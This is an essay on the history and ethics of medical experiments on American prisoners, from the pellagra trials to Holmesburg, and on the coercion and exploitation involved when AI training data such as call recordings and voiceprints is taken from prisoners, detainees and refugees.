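# Experiments on prisoners and the sourcing of AI training data from captive people

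## Captive people, research subjects and training data

From the Second World War until the 1970s, drug companies, universities and government agencies in the United States ran medical experiments on prisoners. In the later years, most of these were tests of new drugs. Press exposure, congressional hearings and federal rules then nearly ended the practice. Companies and governments now use recordings, photographs, conduct records and low-paid clerical work from prisons, detention centres and refugee camps to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Like the prisoners in the earlier experiments, the people held or living in these places have little power to refuse.

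In 1975 the state prison at Jackson, Michigan, held about 5,200 men, and roughly 800 of them had a card in a file that two drug companies shared. According to *Research Involving Prisoners*, a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (1976) that Congress had ordered, when a new trial began, staff pulled cards from the front of the file and explained the study to the men named on them. A man could take part for about what a prison factory job paid, or decline and have his card returned to the file.

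Securus Technologies, a prison telephone company, trained an AI model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons as part of a project to detect talk of crime, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. Because the phone system recorded prisoners' calls, a prisoner could be sure of staying out of the archive only by not phoning anyone, even his mother.

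### Training data, labels and traces

An AI model learns patterns from examples, called its training data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. If a company wants software that recognises talk of smuggling on the phone, the training data might be ten thousand recorded calls. A worker listens to each call and labels it "smuggling" or "nothing of interest". The label is the right answer for that example, and this work is called data labelling. To test the software, the company keeps another five hundred labelled calls out of the training data. These are test data, and a test set that many developers use to compare their systems is called a benchmark.

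A behavioural trace is a record that people leave by doing or saying something. Here it is the recording made when a man rang his sister about a birthday. Some models need few or no labels. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word of a text, so a transcript of the call can be used to train it without hiring anyone to label it.

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Prisons record calls for security, but during the pandemic at least three states used Verus, a monitoring tool from LeoTech, to search those calls for mentions of coronavirus in the hope of tracking outbreaks (The Marshall Project, 2025). That secondary use was arguably benign. Training a commercial product on the same recordings is also a secondary use, and it needs its own justification.

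Some of the best evidence about how prisons collect data concerns voiceprints, which strictly speaking are not training data. A voiceprint is biometric data, a set of measurements of one person's voice that software stores and compares with later calls. The software can already compare voices, so a prison that takes voiceprints is not necessarily training anything. The voiceprint cases are still relevant because they show in unusual detail what happens to prisoners who would rather not hand over their data.

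### Who counts as captive

The National Commission was referring to prisoners when it warned against taking "economic advantage of captive populations". Its definition covered anyone involuntarily confined in a place for people charged with or convicted of crimes. A later committee of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, wanted research oversight to cover every level of custody, including detention centres and community placements. Neither definition covers families in refugee camps.

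From here on, "captive population" refers more widely to people who have little power to refuse a request because of confinement, legal status or dependence on one provider. The dependence criterion is loose, since many free people depend on a single employer or internet company. The useful test is what a person would lose by refusing, and whether anyone else could provide it.

For sentenced prisoners, the consequences of refusing depend heavily on who is asking. At Jackson, a man who declined a drug trial gave up the money from that trial. At the California Medical Facility in Vacaville, a man who often dropped out of studies could expect fewer invitations to later ones. Officials in Texas and in Pinal County, Arizona, told The Intercept (2019) about stricter rules for prison and jail phones. Texas prisoners must enrol their voices to make any calls, and people in Pinal County who decline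 can call only their attorneys. The drug companies asked for far more but left prisoners more room to refuse, so the old experiments were not worse in every respect.

People awaiting trial use the same phones as convicted prisoners but need them more urgently, to raise bail, find a lawyer, keep a job or reach a witness, so losing access harms them most. In a 1975 industry survey that the National Commission summarised, no drug company reported using pretrial detainees in its research. Voice systems, however, are used on them too. The jail in Alachua County, Florida, bought one, and county jails mostly hold people who have not been convicted.

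Immigration detainees are in civil custody, and the US government does not provide them with lawyers. They need the phone to find one and to have relatives gather papers for the case, so giving up calls can mean giving up the case. Some plans would give detainees no chance to refuse. In October 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was asking vendors about software that would build voice profiles from millions of calls already in its archives. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) quotes the agency's reply that it had not specified how long it would keep them.

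The remaining groups may not be locked up. A refugee in a camp often gets food, cash and papers through a single registration system, so refusing an iris scan can mean going without rations. The state that decides an asylum claim also asks for the applicant's fingerprints or the contents of their phone, and a refusal can stall the claim or count against it. Under occupation, the soldiers who photograph people at a checkpoint also decide who passes. Someone who refuses may be unable to reach work or a hospital, and may be arrested.

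### Coercion, undue inducement and exploitation

According to the National Academies' *The National Commission's Deliberations and Findings*, critics of prison research in the 1970s mostly objected that it was coercive and exploitative. Researchers themselves worried that large rewards would impair a prisoner's judgement. These three concerns call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

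Coercion is getting someone to agree by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979, a short statement of research ethics, similarly defines it as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally presents to another to obtain compliance. John Dukes met something close to this at Sing Sing prison in New York. He told The Intercept that a counsellor gave him a sheet of phrases and said he would lose phone access altogether unless he read them into the phone for an automated voice. He had a few months left to serve and a family to call, so he read them, though nobody told him what the recording was for.

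A prison official might argue that a phone call is a privilege, and that asking for a voice sample in return is an offer. Cornel West drew the same distinction in a paper for the National Commission, where he wrote that coercion works by threats and bribery by manipulating incentives. He classed invitations to join research as bribery, and so treated the prisoner's answer as a choice, though one for which prison conditions left little rational basis. Dukes's case would count as coercion under this distinction, because he already had use of the phone and stood to lose it. Texas is less clear because prisoners there must enrol before they can make any calls, so whether the prison is threatening a new arrival or making him an offer depends on whether he was already entitled to phone calls.

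Undue inducement is an offer so attractive in a person's circumstances that it distorts their judgement of the risks. The standard prison example is a series of experiments in Oregon, beginning in 1963, in which researchers irradiated prisoners' testicles. The men also agreed to biopsies and, at the end, a vasectomy. Prison work usually paid 25 cents a day, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. ACHRE, a federal committee that later reviewed American radiation experiments, judged that payments totalling more than $100 could have unduly swayed volunteers in Oregon and in a sister programme in Washington State. At the Oregon rate, $100 was 400 days' pay. ACHRE noted that confinement can make a reward seem worth more than it would outside, though the effect may have varied from man to man. Some of the men were also not properly warned about cancer, which was a separate problem with their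 consent.

Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and it can happen without a threat or a very tempting offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives an example from John Locke, in which a merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. The captain agrees, and is better off with the anchor than without it. The merchant did not cause the danger, but most people still think the price is wrong. The natural way to judge how wrong it is is to compare it with what other buyers pay.

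The drug trials at Jackson prison may have exploited prisoners without coercing them. Participants generally rejected the idea that anyone had coerced them, and when the commissioners asked a group of prisoners whether research in prisons should stop, every one of them said no. The participants' strongest objection was to the pay, which the prison held down to the level of its factory jobs. Joseph Stetler, president of the drug manufacturers' association, told the commissioners that the rate could rise substantially and still be insignificant beside the cost of developing a drug. If the companies would have had to pay free volunteers more for the same trial, they were profiting from the prisoners' inability to sell their time elsewhere, which is exploitation even if the men took part willingly.

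The companies did not set the rate alone. A review committee drew it up and the state corrections department approved it. Keeping pay near prison wages is the usual guard against undue inducement, because a higher offer may overwhelm captive people's judgement of the risk. But low pay also gives the buyer a bargain because the people are captive. This dilemma arises whenever captive people are paid, and it is hardest to resolve when the risk is high. The case for a low ceiling is much weaker for work that can hardly injure anyone.

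Coercion and undue inducement are ways of getting people to consent, so neither concept applies when nobody asks for consent, as happens in much data collection.

### Five sources of pressure

The pressures that make refusal difficult or impossible vary with the kind of data. Five pressures account for most cases, and several can affect the same person at once.

1. One company or agency controls the only practical way to reach family. A Texas corrections spokesman called voice enrolment "the lock and key" to the state's prison phones. The pressure extends to people outside, because New York's system can take a voiceprint from whoever answers the call. AI monitoring is now a default part of many prison phone services, as The Marshall Project found, and the tools keep growing: Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, covered a LEO Technologies product that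 appeared in July 2026.

2. The institution has to keep records. A prison photographs the people it admits and writes down their infractions, whether they like it or not. The record exists before anyone thinks of training a model on it, so a developer can go to the institution for permission and never speak to the people in the files.

3. Paid work is scarce. Where a day's wage is a few cents and the days are empty, a labelling job can attract people for the same reasons that a drug trial did. The National Commission held that prisoners should be able to get adequate food, hygiene, medical care and income without taking part in research. Such a floor would make it easier to turn down other kinds of work as well.

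4. Aid or legal status depends on giving data. The agency that asks for the iris scan or the fingerprints also controls the ration card or the residence permit.

5. Someone intercepts the data without notice. Securus's 2019 contract with Alachua County provided for "a covert voice print enrollment process". A person who does not know about the collection cannot object to it, and cannot decide to say less on the phone.

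### From bodies to data and work

Which lessons from the bodily experiments apply when the thing taken is data or work?

The principle that seems most applicable to training data concerns how researchers choose their subjects. The National Commission did not accept that administrative convenience or availability was enough to justify using prisoners, and the Belmont Report has a similar warning about groups that researchers select for their "easy availability". Clare Garvie, then at Georgetown Law's privacy centre, told The Intercept that it was no surprise to see voice databases around prisons, because the data were so easy to collect there. The objection is to placing a burden on people because they happen to be within reach, even when the research is not physically invasive, so it seems to apply fully to data collection.

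The same commission thought that surveys, psychological tests and analyses of demographic data rarely carried any risk, and it attached far lighter conditions to them than to drug trials. Those lighter conditions covered only studies of prisons and imprisonment in which subjects faced minimal risk and no more than inconvenience, so a company that cited them to defend training on prison records would have a weaker case than it might seem. A recording that can lead to a new charge, or put a friend under suspicion for taking calls from two prisoners, is more than an inconvenience.

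Withdrawal also works differently for data than for drug trials. A man at Jackson could leave a study at any time, and the study could then do nothing more to his body, but deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Each call also records a second person, who has often never been in custody. The benefits are distributed differently too. The National Commission complained that the social classes from which prisoners often come seldom got the full benefit of medical progress. Call monitoring, by contrast, is used on the population that supplied the data. Futurism's *Collect Call* reports that Securus built the Texas model for use in Texas. Some prisoners may benefit from the monitoring, since others do steal their phone codes or threaten their families for money, but the rest supply examples for a system meant to catch them in wrongdoing.

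Labelling data raises a different difficulty because it looks like an ordinary job. Opponents of prison experiments argued that research was unlike other dangerous work because a research subject is paid to take the risk itself, whereas a miner's risk is a by-product of digging coal. That argument doesn't apply to a prisoner who labels pictures. But the complaints about pay and the lack of any other work apply to him as directly as they did to the men at Jackson.

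## How American prisons became testing sites

Before 1940, American researchers seldom experimented on prisoners. By 1975, drug companies were testing new drugs on thousands of them, some in buildings the companies had put up on prison grounds. Researchers first justified experiments on prisoners as a way to explain a regional disease, then as a way to help win a war, and later as a way to meet the drug regulator's demands.

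### Pardons for pellagra

In 1914 pellagra killed more people in Mississippi than typhoid, smallpox, measles, influenza and three other infections combined. The disease begins with skin eruptions and ends in mental deterioration and death. People commonly believed it was infectious, but Joseph Goldberger, a physician in the federal Public Health Service, suspected that the cause was the diet of the southern poor, mostly fat, meal and molasses. To prove it, he wanted to feed that diet to healthy people until they became ill.

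Goldberger had noticed that nobody at the Rankin Prison Farm, near Jackson, Mississippi, had pellagra, although it was common all around the farm. Harkness suggests in *Prisoners and Pellagra* (1996) that Goldberger got the idea of using prisoners from Richard Strong, an American scientist in the Philippines. In 1912 Strong had given condemned men beriberi by feeding them mainly polished rice, and one died. Governor Earl Brewer of Mississippi worried that a death at Rankin would look like murder. Goldberger pointed to patients he had cured at two orphanages, and Brewer agreed to pardon the men who took part. When Brewer read the menu to one convict, the man said he was already eating that diet.

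Brewer picked 12 men from a surplus of volunteers. All were white, and half were murderers serving life. Goldberger and Wheeler reported in *Experimental Pellagra in the Human Subject Brought About by a Restricted Diet* that guards kept the men apart from the other convicts day and night. The men began the diet in April 1915. By the end of October, 6 of the 11 who remained had pellagra, and on November 1 Brewer gave each man his pardon, a civilian suit and $5.

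Goldberger had the right answer, and defenders of prison research cited his experiment for decades. His subjects also seem to have heard the risks plainly, unlike many later subjects. But a pardon is about as strong an inducement as a state can offer. It is arguable whether the inducement was undue, because a man serving life could weigh the danger soberly and still accept.

One of the lifers, Guy James, wrote to Brewer during the experiment, pleading for early release from both the diet and the prison. Brewer refused, then told a newspaper editor that James had begged to go back and serve his life sentence. Harkness read the letters and found this to be false. Brewer was trying to make the diet sound worse than prison, because people in James's home town thought the pardon far too generous. Brewer and Goldberger had kept the experiment quiet because they feared the public would object to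 using prisoners this way, but Harkness found only one published complaint about coercion or exploitation, from a campaigner against vivisection.

### Addiction research and the war

The first lasting programme began in 1934 at the federal prison in Leavenworth, Kansas, where researchers gave prisoners opioid painkillers to find out how addictive the drugs were. The Addiction Research Center in Lexington, Kentucky, later took over this work, using prisoners with a history of narcotic abuse. Its director, William Martin, told the National Commission in 1976 that he knew of no other population in which such studies would be as valid and safe.

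This argument supports studying people with a history of addiction under close supervision, since it would be worse to give an addictive drug to people who had never taken one, and a researcher can't easily tell what else a drug user outside prison is taking. But a hospital could provide that supervision. Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired the hearings in the House Judiciary Committee's *Prison Inmates in Medical Research* (1976), also cited reports that people in the Lexington drug tests had received no aftercare.

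The Second World War made prison experiments respectable. American troops were catching malaria, and researchers infected prisoners with it to test new drugs. *Respect for bioethical principles and human rights in prisons* puts the number of infected prisoners at more than 400. The best-known project was the University of Chicago's at Stateville, the Illinois state penitentiary. Harcourt (2011), in *Making Willing Bodies*, quotes the form on which a prisoner declared, "I assume all the risks of this experiment". He also absolved the university, its researchers and the state of Illinois of responsibility, on behalf of himself and his heirs.

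Nathan Leopold, a Stateville prisoner who had malaria in the project, wrote in his memoir that the headache made him think his skull would split. He also recorded at least one death connected with the drug tests. According to The Microbiologist, James Tabery and colleagues at the University of Utah have shown that the project eventually included Black prisoners, contrary to the usual account that researchers left them out because they believed the myth that Black people were immune to malaria. Tabery's team also showed that these prisoners' participation helped reveal the genetic basis of some adverse drug reactions.

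State commissions reviewed the wartime programmes and endorsed them as a contribution to the national interest. A second justification was that prisoners owed society something and could make amends by taking part. The American Medical Association (AMA) thought the experience so good for a prisoner's character that it formally opposed extending the privilege to people convicted of particularly serious crimes. The AMA's position is hard to reconcile with the second justification, because if taking part was a way to make amends, the worst offenders should have been accepted first.

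### Stateville at Nuremberg

In December 1946 American prosecutors at Nuremberg put 23 people, 20 of them physicians, on trial for murders and tortures committed in the name of medical science. *New paper sheds light on experience of Black prisoners*, which summarises the Utah research, reports that lawyers for the German doctors introduced text and pictures from a *Life* magazine article about Stateville prison. The implication was that Americans also experimented on convicts.

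Andrew Ivy, a leading American medical researcher whom the AMA had appointed to advise the prosecution, gave the reply. ACHRE's *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial* recounts that Ivy had already written a set of rules for human experiments, the first of which called for volunteers "in the absence of coercion in any form". The AMA adopted a shortened version on December 11, 1946, two days after the trial opened. Ivy testified in June 1947 that American doctors followed these principles. Under cross-examination he conceded that nobody had printed them before December 1946, but said doctors had understood them "as a matter of common practice".

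Harkness (1996), in *Nuremberg and the Issue of Wartime Experiments on US Prisoners*, found that Ivy had encouraged the governor of Illinois, Dwight Green, to appoint a committee to evaluate the state's prison research, and had offered to chair it. Late in the trial, Ivy cited the authority of this Green Committee, which had never met, when he testified that research on American prisoners was ethically ideal.

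Ivy also argued that the Stateville men had consented and the Nazis' victims had not. That is a very large difference, but it doesn't show that the consent at Stateville was free in the sense his own first rule required. The court heard no independent finding on that point, because Ivy, who vouched for the research, also chaired the committee he cited. After the trial, the AMA's journal published the committee's report, which lent support to further experiments on prisoners.

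The judges took several of Ivy's rules almost word for word into the Nuremberg Code, their statement of what makes an experiment on people permissible. The code required subjects to be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice", but it did not expressly rule out ordinary convicts. An early draft of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's 1964 code of research ethics, said researchers should not use people in prisons and reformatories, whom it described as "captive groups". According to *Prisoners as Research Subjects*, the drafters dropped the provision, reportedly because of pressure from the United States. *The Stateville penitentiary malaria experiments* (2013) notes that commentators once held up the Stateville project as a model of ethical research, but later ones treat it as a standard example of abuse.

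### Research money and the 1962 drug law

Experiments on prisoners continued after the war, even though the patriotic argument for them no longer applied. The government and the public enthusiastically supported medical research, which grew enormously, and many of the new projects used prisoners. Most of this research was nontherapeutic, meaning that it was not intended to improve the subjects' health. From 1953, for example, Chester Southam studied how the body fights cancer by injecting foreign cancer cells into 300 cancer patients and 300 healthy men at the Ohio State Penitentiary. *Back to WHAT* reports that the prisoners rejected the cells within four to six weeks, while the patients took between six weeks and three months.

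Other researchers infected prisoners to study vaccines and treatments. Representative Parren Mitchell told the House Judiciary Committee about a Maryland prisoner named Jones, who was hospitalized three times in eight months because of one study. After his release on parole in 1971, Jones fell ill again while driving a tractor, and the state police had to fly him to Baltimore. A senior member of the infectious disease staff there accused him of complaining to get money. Back in prison in 1972 and short of money, Jones signed up for typhoid, cholera and shigella tests. Those also made him sick, and he lost his prison job. This account comes from Mitchell, who wrote a bill to ban such research in federal prisons, but it suggests how one study could lead to the next.

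Drug companies became the main users of prisoners as test subjects after 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, and Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which tightened the requirements for testing drugs' safety and effectiveness. Under the new rules, each drug had to be tested first in a phase 1 trial, in which healthy volunteers take the drug so that researchers can learn how the body handles it and what dose is safe. The volunteers gain no medical benefit and may have to live under supervision for weeks. Companies did much of this testing on prisoners.

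No law required researchers to use prisoners. Two employees of the drug company Merck surveyed foreign practice for the National Commission, covering seven European countries, five English-speaking ones, four in Latin America, and Japan. All of them allowed at least some early drug studies in healthy people, but almost none allowed them in prisoners. Researchers there used students, civil servants and medical staff, or went straight to patients with the disease. Some of those countries may still have benefited from American prison trials. Several required longer safety studies in volunteers before they would register a drug, and the two employees assumed that companies often got the data elsewhere.

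American companies said that prisons offered a controlled environment and close monitoring. John Arnold, who had tested drugs in prisons for 29 years, disagreed. He told the National Commission that contraband drugs in prisons could seriously distort a trial, and that more of his subjects had dropped out there than in his later studies of free volunteers. Arnold by then ran a testing centre for free volunteers in Kansas City, which gave him a financial interest in the question, but he admitted that testing there cost more, chiefly because it needed more supervision and closer medical control. Eli Lilly, which tested drugs on both groups at a hospital in Indianapolis, paid free volunteers $7 a day and prisoners $3, the most the prison allowed. Cost and convenience probably explain the companies' preference for prisons better than scientific control does.

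### Jackson and Vacaville

The drug companies Parke-Davis and Upjohn built their own research units on the grounds of the state prison at Jackson, Michigan, the largest penitentiary in the country. When members of the National Commission visited in November 1975, they found an orderly system for supplying the units with prisoners.

On arrival, a new prisoner received an information packet that mentioned the research programme. Research staff did not approach him again unless he asked. If he did, they explained the programme at a group meeting, and if he was still interested, they gave him a physical examination and laboratory tests. He also needed an IQ of at least 70 and the approval of the prison authorities. Once he had met these requirements, his card went into the shared file from which the companies drew their subjects.

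About half the studies required the prisoner to live in the research unit, and his pay depended on the procedures. A physician was present or on call at all times. The prison left his participation out of his official record so that the parole board would not learn of it.

A committee of five physicians, two lawyers and one other lay member reviewed every study before it began, and the director of the corrections department also had to approve it. The companies told the committee about adverse reactions at once. This oversight was fairly thorough by the standards of the time, but the visitors found that a sample consent form wrongly implied that prisoners could not leave a study early. The companies called this a mistake and promised to correct it.

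Getting into the research pool at Jackson was a kind of privilege. Black men made up almost 68 percent of the prisoners outside the pool but only about 31 percent of those in it, and a strikingly high share of the subjects lived in the prison's two honour blocks. Some men complained that officials kept them out arbitrarily. Harkness argues that this pattern goes back to the pellagra squad, because staff and prisoners usually saw experiments and their rewards as something for people near the top of the prison's social ladder. The figures are evidence against the simple view that researchers picked on the men with the lowest standing, but they don't show that the research was harmless to Black prisoners.

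The California Medical Facility at Vacaville was a prison for about 1,400 men, most of whom had medical or psychiatric problems. Faculty from the University of California's medical school ran most of the research there, which included skin-sensitivity tests and trials of mild painkillers and antihistamines. Volunteers signed a roster, and researchers took names in numerical order. Each volunteer started with a skin test and could then move on to better-paid drug studies. Security rules barred a quarter of the prisoners from taking part.

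At Vacaville, a prisoners' council also reviewed every research project and could veto any of them. At Jackson, a man could refuse to take part in a study, but the review committee had no seat for a prisoner, and the men had no collective way to stop a study or bargain over its terms. The commission did not report whether the Vacaville council ever used its veto, so the veto's practical value is hard to judge.

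The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center studied five prisons for the commission and found that outside review committees rejected few proposals but usually required changes, most often to the consent procedures. Reviewers and researchers had worked together for years and knew what to expect of each other. Once a study was under way, few committee members monitored it.

### Holmesburg

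Albert Kligman, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked with much less supervision. From the early 1950s until the mid-1970s, doctors tested products on hundreds of men at Holmesburg, a Philadelphia city jail, with the cooperation of the university and prison officials. *Acres of Skin* (Hornblum, 1998) reconstructs the programme from interviews with dozens of prisoners and with the doctors and officials responsible. The title comes from Kligman's description of what he saw when he first walked into the jail.

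Kligman began with small clinical trials typical of a medical school professor, and medical students came to Holmesburg to train in dermatology. Companies then noticed his supply of cheap subjects. The Village Voice's *Lab Rats* (1998) lists Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson, the cosmetics firm Helena Rubinstein, the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and the US Army among his clients. Quillette's *The Philadelphia Experiments* (2022) describes how the city did not supervise the work. Kligman remembered this fondly: "No one asked me what I was doing. It was a wonderful time."

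The most common experiment was the patch test. Researchers marked a grid on a man's back, put a different lotion or ointment in each square, and covered the squares with gauze and adhesive strips. The tests left some men with permanent scars. Decades later, former prisoners could recognise one another at Philadelphia swimming pools by the patterns on their backs. Roy Williams, who agreed to test a shampoo, told Hornblum that his hair fell out.

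Many of the products tested were mundane, such as face cream, perfume, detergent and deodorant. But the doctors also tested radioactive isotopes and chemical warfare agents, and during the 1950s they inoculated men with the viruses that cause warts, herpes and shingles, according to *Subjects or objects* (2007). Hornblum, who encountered the programme while working at the jail, found that men were willing to talk about the experiments but had no idea what they were testing. If so, the consent at Holmesburg was defective even if prisoners were free to refuse.

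The dioxin tests are the most serious documented case. In 1965 and 1966, Dow Chemical paid Kligman $10,000 to study how dioxin, the main poison in the herbicide Agent Orange, affects human skin. Reiter (2009) reports in *Experimentation on Prisoners* that Kligman exposed about 75 prisoners and used a dose 468 times greater than the one in Dow's protocol.

The dioxin's effects on the men are less certain. The records were destroyed, and when the Environmental Protection Agency investigated in 1981, it could not establish exactly who had taken part, so nobody could trace the long-term effects. Men from Kligman's skin experiments of those years have reported scars, blisters, cysts and rashes that never went away. At least two sued Dow in the 1980s and settled for undisclosed sums, but the settlements don't show whether dioxin harmed them. The evidence for scars from the patch tests is stronger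 because the scars are visible.

Stetler, of the drug manufacturers' association, told the National Commission that to the best of his knowledge no prisoner had died or suffered permanent injury in research sponsored by drug companies. But the companies had no good way to find out, because former prisoners were unlikely to go back to a prison for a check-up, as Arnold pointed out at the time.

Accounts of the men's pay vary widely. *Past abuses tar studies with prison populations* (2003) gives $2 to $3 a day and reports that the jail collected hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees from sponsors. *Subjects or objects* gives up to $1,500 a month. Both could be true if a few risky or demanding studies paid far more than the routine ones. Even the lower figure exceeded the wage in the jail's workshops, which was usually 15 to 25 cents a day. Kligman also benefited from his work at Holmesburg,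 which contributed to Retin-A, the skin treatment for which he is better known.

### How much testing depended on prisoners

The experiments at Holmesburg had ended by the summer of 1975, when the National Commission asked every state about research in its prisons. Twenty-one states permitted biomedical research, but only seven had any under way. In all seven, it was mainly drug and cosmetic testing that did not benefit the subjects' health. The survey did not cover city and county jails like Holmesburg, where Kligman had worked.

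Stetler's association asked its member companies about their use of prisoners in 1975. The fifty-one companies that replied accounted for three-quarters of the members' spending on research and development. Sixteen used prisoners, and fourteen of those ran phase 1 trials on them, with nearly 3,600 men and women in 100 studies of 71 substances. The companies named eight state prisons and six city or county ones, and ten companies used only minimum-security sites.

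Stetler told the commission that 85 percent of all phase 1 testing took place on prisoners. This seems to conflict with the survey from the same period, in which prisoners made up a median of 50 percent of phase 1 subjects at companies that used them, with a range from 2 to 100 percent.

These numbers measure different things. A median of company shares gives every company equal weight, however many people it tests. Suppose one company tests drugs on 1,000 people, 950 of them prisoners; a second tests on 100, 50 of them prisoners; and a third tests on 50, one of them a prisoner. The median share is 50 percent, but prisoners are 1,001 of the 1,150 subjects, or 87 percent. So Stetler's estimate could be right if the companies that relied most on prisoners also did most of the testing. The survey median also leaves out companies that used no prisoners, whereas his estimate is supposed to cover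 the whole industry.

Stetler's estimate of 85 percent still looks high. If the 3,600 prisoners in the survey were 85 percent of the subjects at the companies that replied, those companies tested new drugs on only about 635 people outside prison. That number would have to cover the students, soldiers and company employees at the firms that used prisoners, as well as everyone at the 35 firms that did not. Half of the firms that used prisoners drew at least half their subjects from outside prison. The estimate could still be right, since some of the 35 other firms may have run few phase 1 trials or none. The commission could not calculate even an average share from the data it received, so the figure remains an informed guess by the industry's chief spokesman, who was arguing at the time that drug development would suffer without prisons.

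## Whether a prisoner can consent

Drug companies needed prisoners' consent, even if they needed prisons as badly as Stetler claimed. Researchers at Stateville, Jackson and Vacaville all used consent forms, but critics argued that an agreement made in prison did not count. Defenders replied that ignoring it insulted the men who had made it. The National Commission gathered philosophy papers, interviews and a survey on the question, and mostly sided with the critics. It also relied on a separate argument about fairness, which would apply even if every prisoner's consent were genuine.

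### The argument from free choice

The Nuremberg Code requires subjects to be "so situated" that they can choose freely. This wording makes a person's surroundings part of the test, so a sane and well-informed man can fail it because of where he lives. The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers may experiment on people only if those people freely agree.
2. Whether someone agrees freely depends partly on his surroundings.
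3. Prisoners are poor, idle, often in danger and dependent on officials, and these pressures can push a man into something he would otherwise turn down.
4. In American prisons the pressures are so strong that agreement to an experiment is not free enough.
5. Researchers should therefore stop experimenting on American prisoners, at least until the prisons change.

Few people denied that subjects had to agree freely, or that prison puts pressure on people. The dispute was over how much pressure was too much for consent to be free. Roy Branson, an ethicist at Georgetown University, discussed this in a paper in the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Appendix to Report and Recommendations* (1976). Some critics thought no prison could allow free consent. Branson thought an ideal prison might, but doubted that any American prison did.

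Branson's evidence came mostly from sociology. Erving Goffman had described prisons as "total institutions", where people sleep, work and spend their free time in one place under one authority. Gresham Sykes, who studied a maximum-security prison in New Jersey, suggested that small pleasures matter far more to men who have almost none, so the threat of losing them is a stronger motive than outsiders realise. John Arnold, the veteran prison researcher, and two colleagues had reported that volunteers came to see the research physician almost as a parent, and that many would do anything he told them to. Many prisoners also had no fixed release date and did not know what would persuade a parole board, so they could easily hope that volunteering would help.

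None of this shows that prisoners can't make decisions. They choose prison jobs, such as stamping licence plates, and nobody thought them incapable of agreeing to the work. Branson replied that a prisoner's consent to a drug trial should be about as free as a free person's consent to the same trial, which is a much higher standard than being able to make a decision. One of his reasons was that a prisoner who refuses can usually change his mind later, while one who takes part may have to live with the effects permanently, so he wanted more assurance that consent was free than that refusal was.

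A Michigan court had gone further in 1973, in a case over experimental brain surgery on a man confined as a "criminal sexual psychopath". The court held that he could not validly consent, even if he understood the operation, because confinement had weakened his capacity to decide and left him in an unequal position. Robert Burt, a law professor who helped argue the case, didn't think the man's choice was irrational. He opposed the surgery because he feared what society would become if it treated prisoners as a different species, and he admitted that a ban would protect the public more than the prisoner. The sociologist Jackwell Susman, in another paper for the National Commission, disagreed with the court about what confinement does to people. He thought prisoners kept their identities and a good deal of influence over prison life, and that at least some could give valid consent.

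### The reply from respect

Defenders of prison research also started from respect for the individual. A federal appeals court had held that a prisoner keeps every right of an ordinary citizen except those the law takes away, expressly or by necessary implication, and no law took away his right to volunteer. The state had also convicted him on the assumption that he was responsible for his actions, so it would be odd for it to decide that he was no longer capable of making choices in prison. Stetler added that a ban would remove one more choice from a life that already had few.

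The National Commission agreed that this seemed right at first glance, but it preferred another interpretation of respect. Under that interpretation, when people regularly do things they would avoid if they were stronger or better off, respecting them means protecting them from whatever seems to be forcing their choices. The commissioners accepted that participants said they were acting freely, but concluded that poverty and deprivation in prison compromised that freedom.

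As stated, this principle rules out too much. Most people who clean offices at night would stop if they were rich, but banning the work wouldn't show them respect. Arnold's volunteers in Kansas City were free to leave and get another job if they could find one. Of the last 150, about 90 percent were recently or seasonally unemployed, and roughly 60 percent had been in prison. Imprisonment evidently wasn't the only reason that men like these signed up for drug trials. Unless the commission's principle is amended to distinguish a prison from an ordinary poor neighbourhood, it also rules out the trials at Arnold's centre.

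The most important difference between prisoners and poor people outside is probably that prison officials control a prisoner's alternatives. They decide whether he can work, what he earns, where he sleeps and whom he can complain to. They can make a research programme attractive by leaving everything else as it is. Allan Lawson of the Prisoners' Rights Council of Pennsylvania told the National Commission that research gave prison administrators an excuse to neglect housing, medical care and jobs. An unemployed man in Kansas City may also have no better options, but his recruiter isn't working with the people who took them away.

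Lawson thought that truly voluntary consent was impossible in the prisons of the day, but his council would have let some of the safer research continue until prisoners had other ways to earn money. These positions seem inconsistent only if compromised consent always justifies a ban. A ban stops prisoners from earning money through research but doesn't address their poverty. Branson hoped that the shock of a moratorium would push officials to reform the prisons, and much of the case for his policy depends on whether that would happen.

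### Threats, offers and risky work

Cornel West, then a young fellow at Harvard, thought that prisoners who joined experiments had made a real choice, but that such choices were a bad basis for research. He distinguished threats from offers by what would have happened otherwise, and he borrowed a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day he promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. Nozick called this a threat, because he thought it should be compared with the morning the slave would prefer, when nobody beats him. Compared with a normal morning, it would look like an offer. West said that prisoners were different because the state had a good reason to lock them up.

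That answer works for imprisonment but not for everything that happens in a prison. West acknowledged in a footnote that he was defending only the removal of offenders from society, and that one could rightly condemn prison conditions. A research subject stayed in prison but got money, and in a residential study he also got a better place to live. If the state owes every prisoner a safe bed, then providing one only in return for taking an experimental drug looks a lot like the slave owner's bargain. Offering the fee is different, since the state does not owe a prisoner a drug company's money. So the same study might coerce a man who joined because he was afraid of his cellblock but only tempt one who joined to buy cigarettes.

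West's own objection was that a choice needs a rational basis, which requires a reasonable range of alternatives. He compared the volunteer to a hotel guest who leaves a filthy room for the only other one available, which is cleaner. The move is sensible, but it is little evidence of what the guest would choose in a decent hotel. West therefore wanted researchers to stop using prisoners until conditions improved. He was also inclined to exclude the chronically unemployed, which is consistent but would have ruled out most of Arnold's volunteers. The weakness of his position is that excluding prisoners takes away the better of their two options, and doesn't help them unless someone also improves prison conditions.

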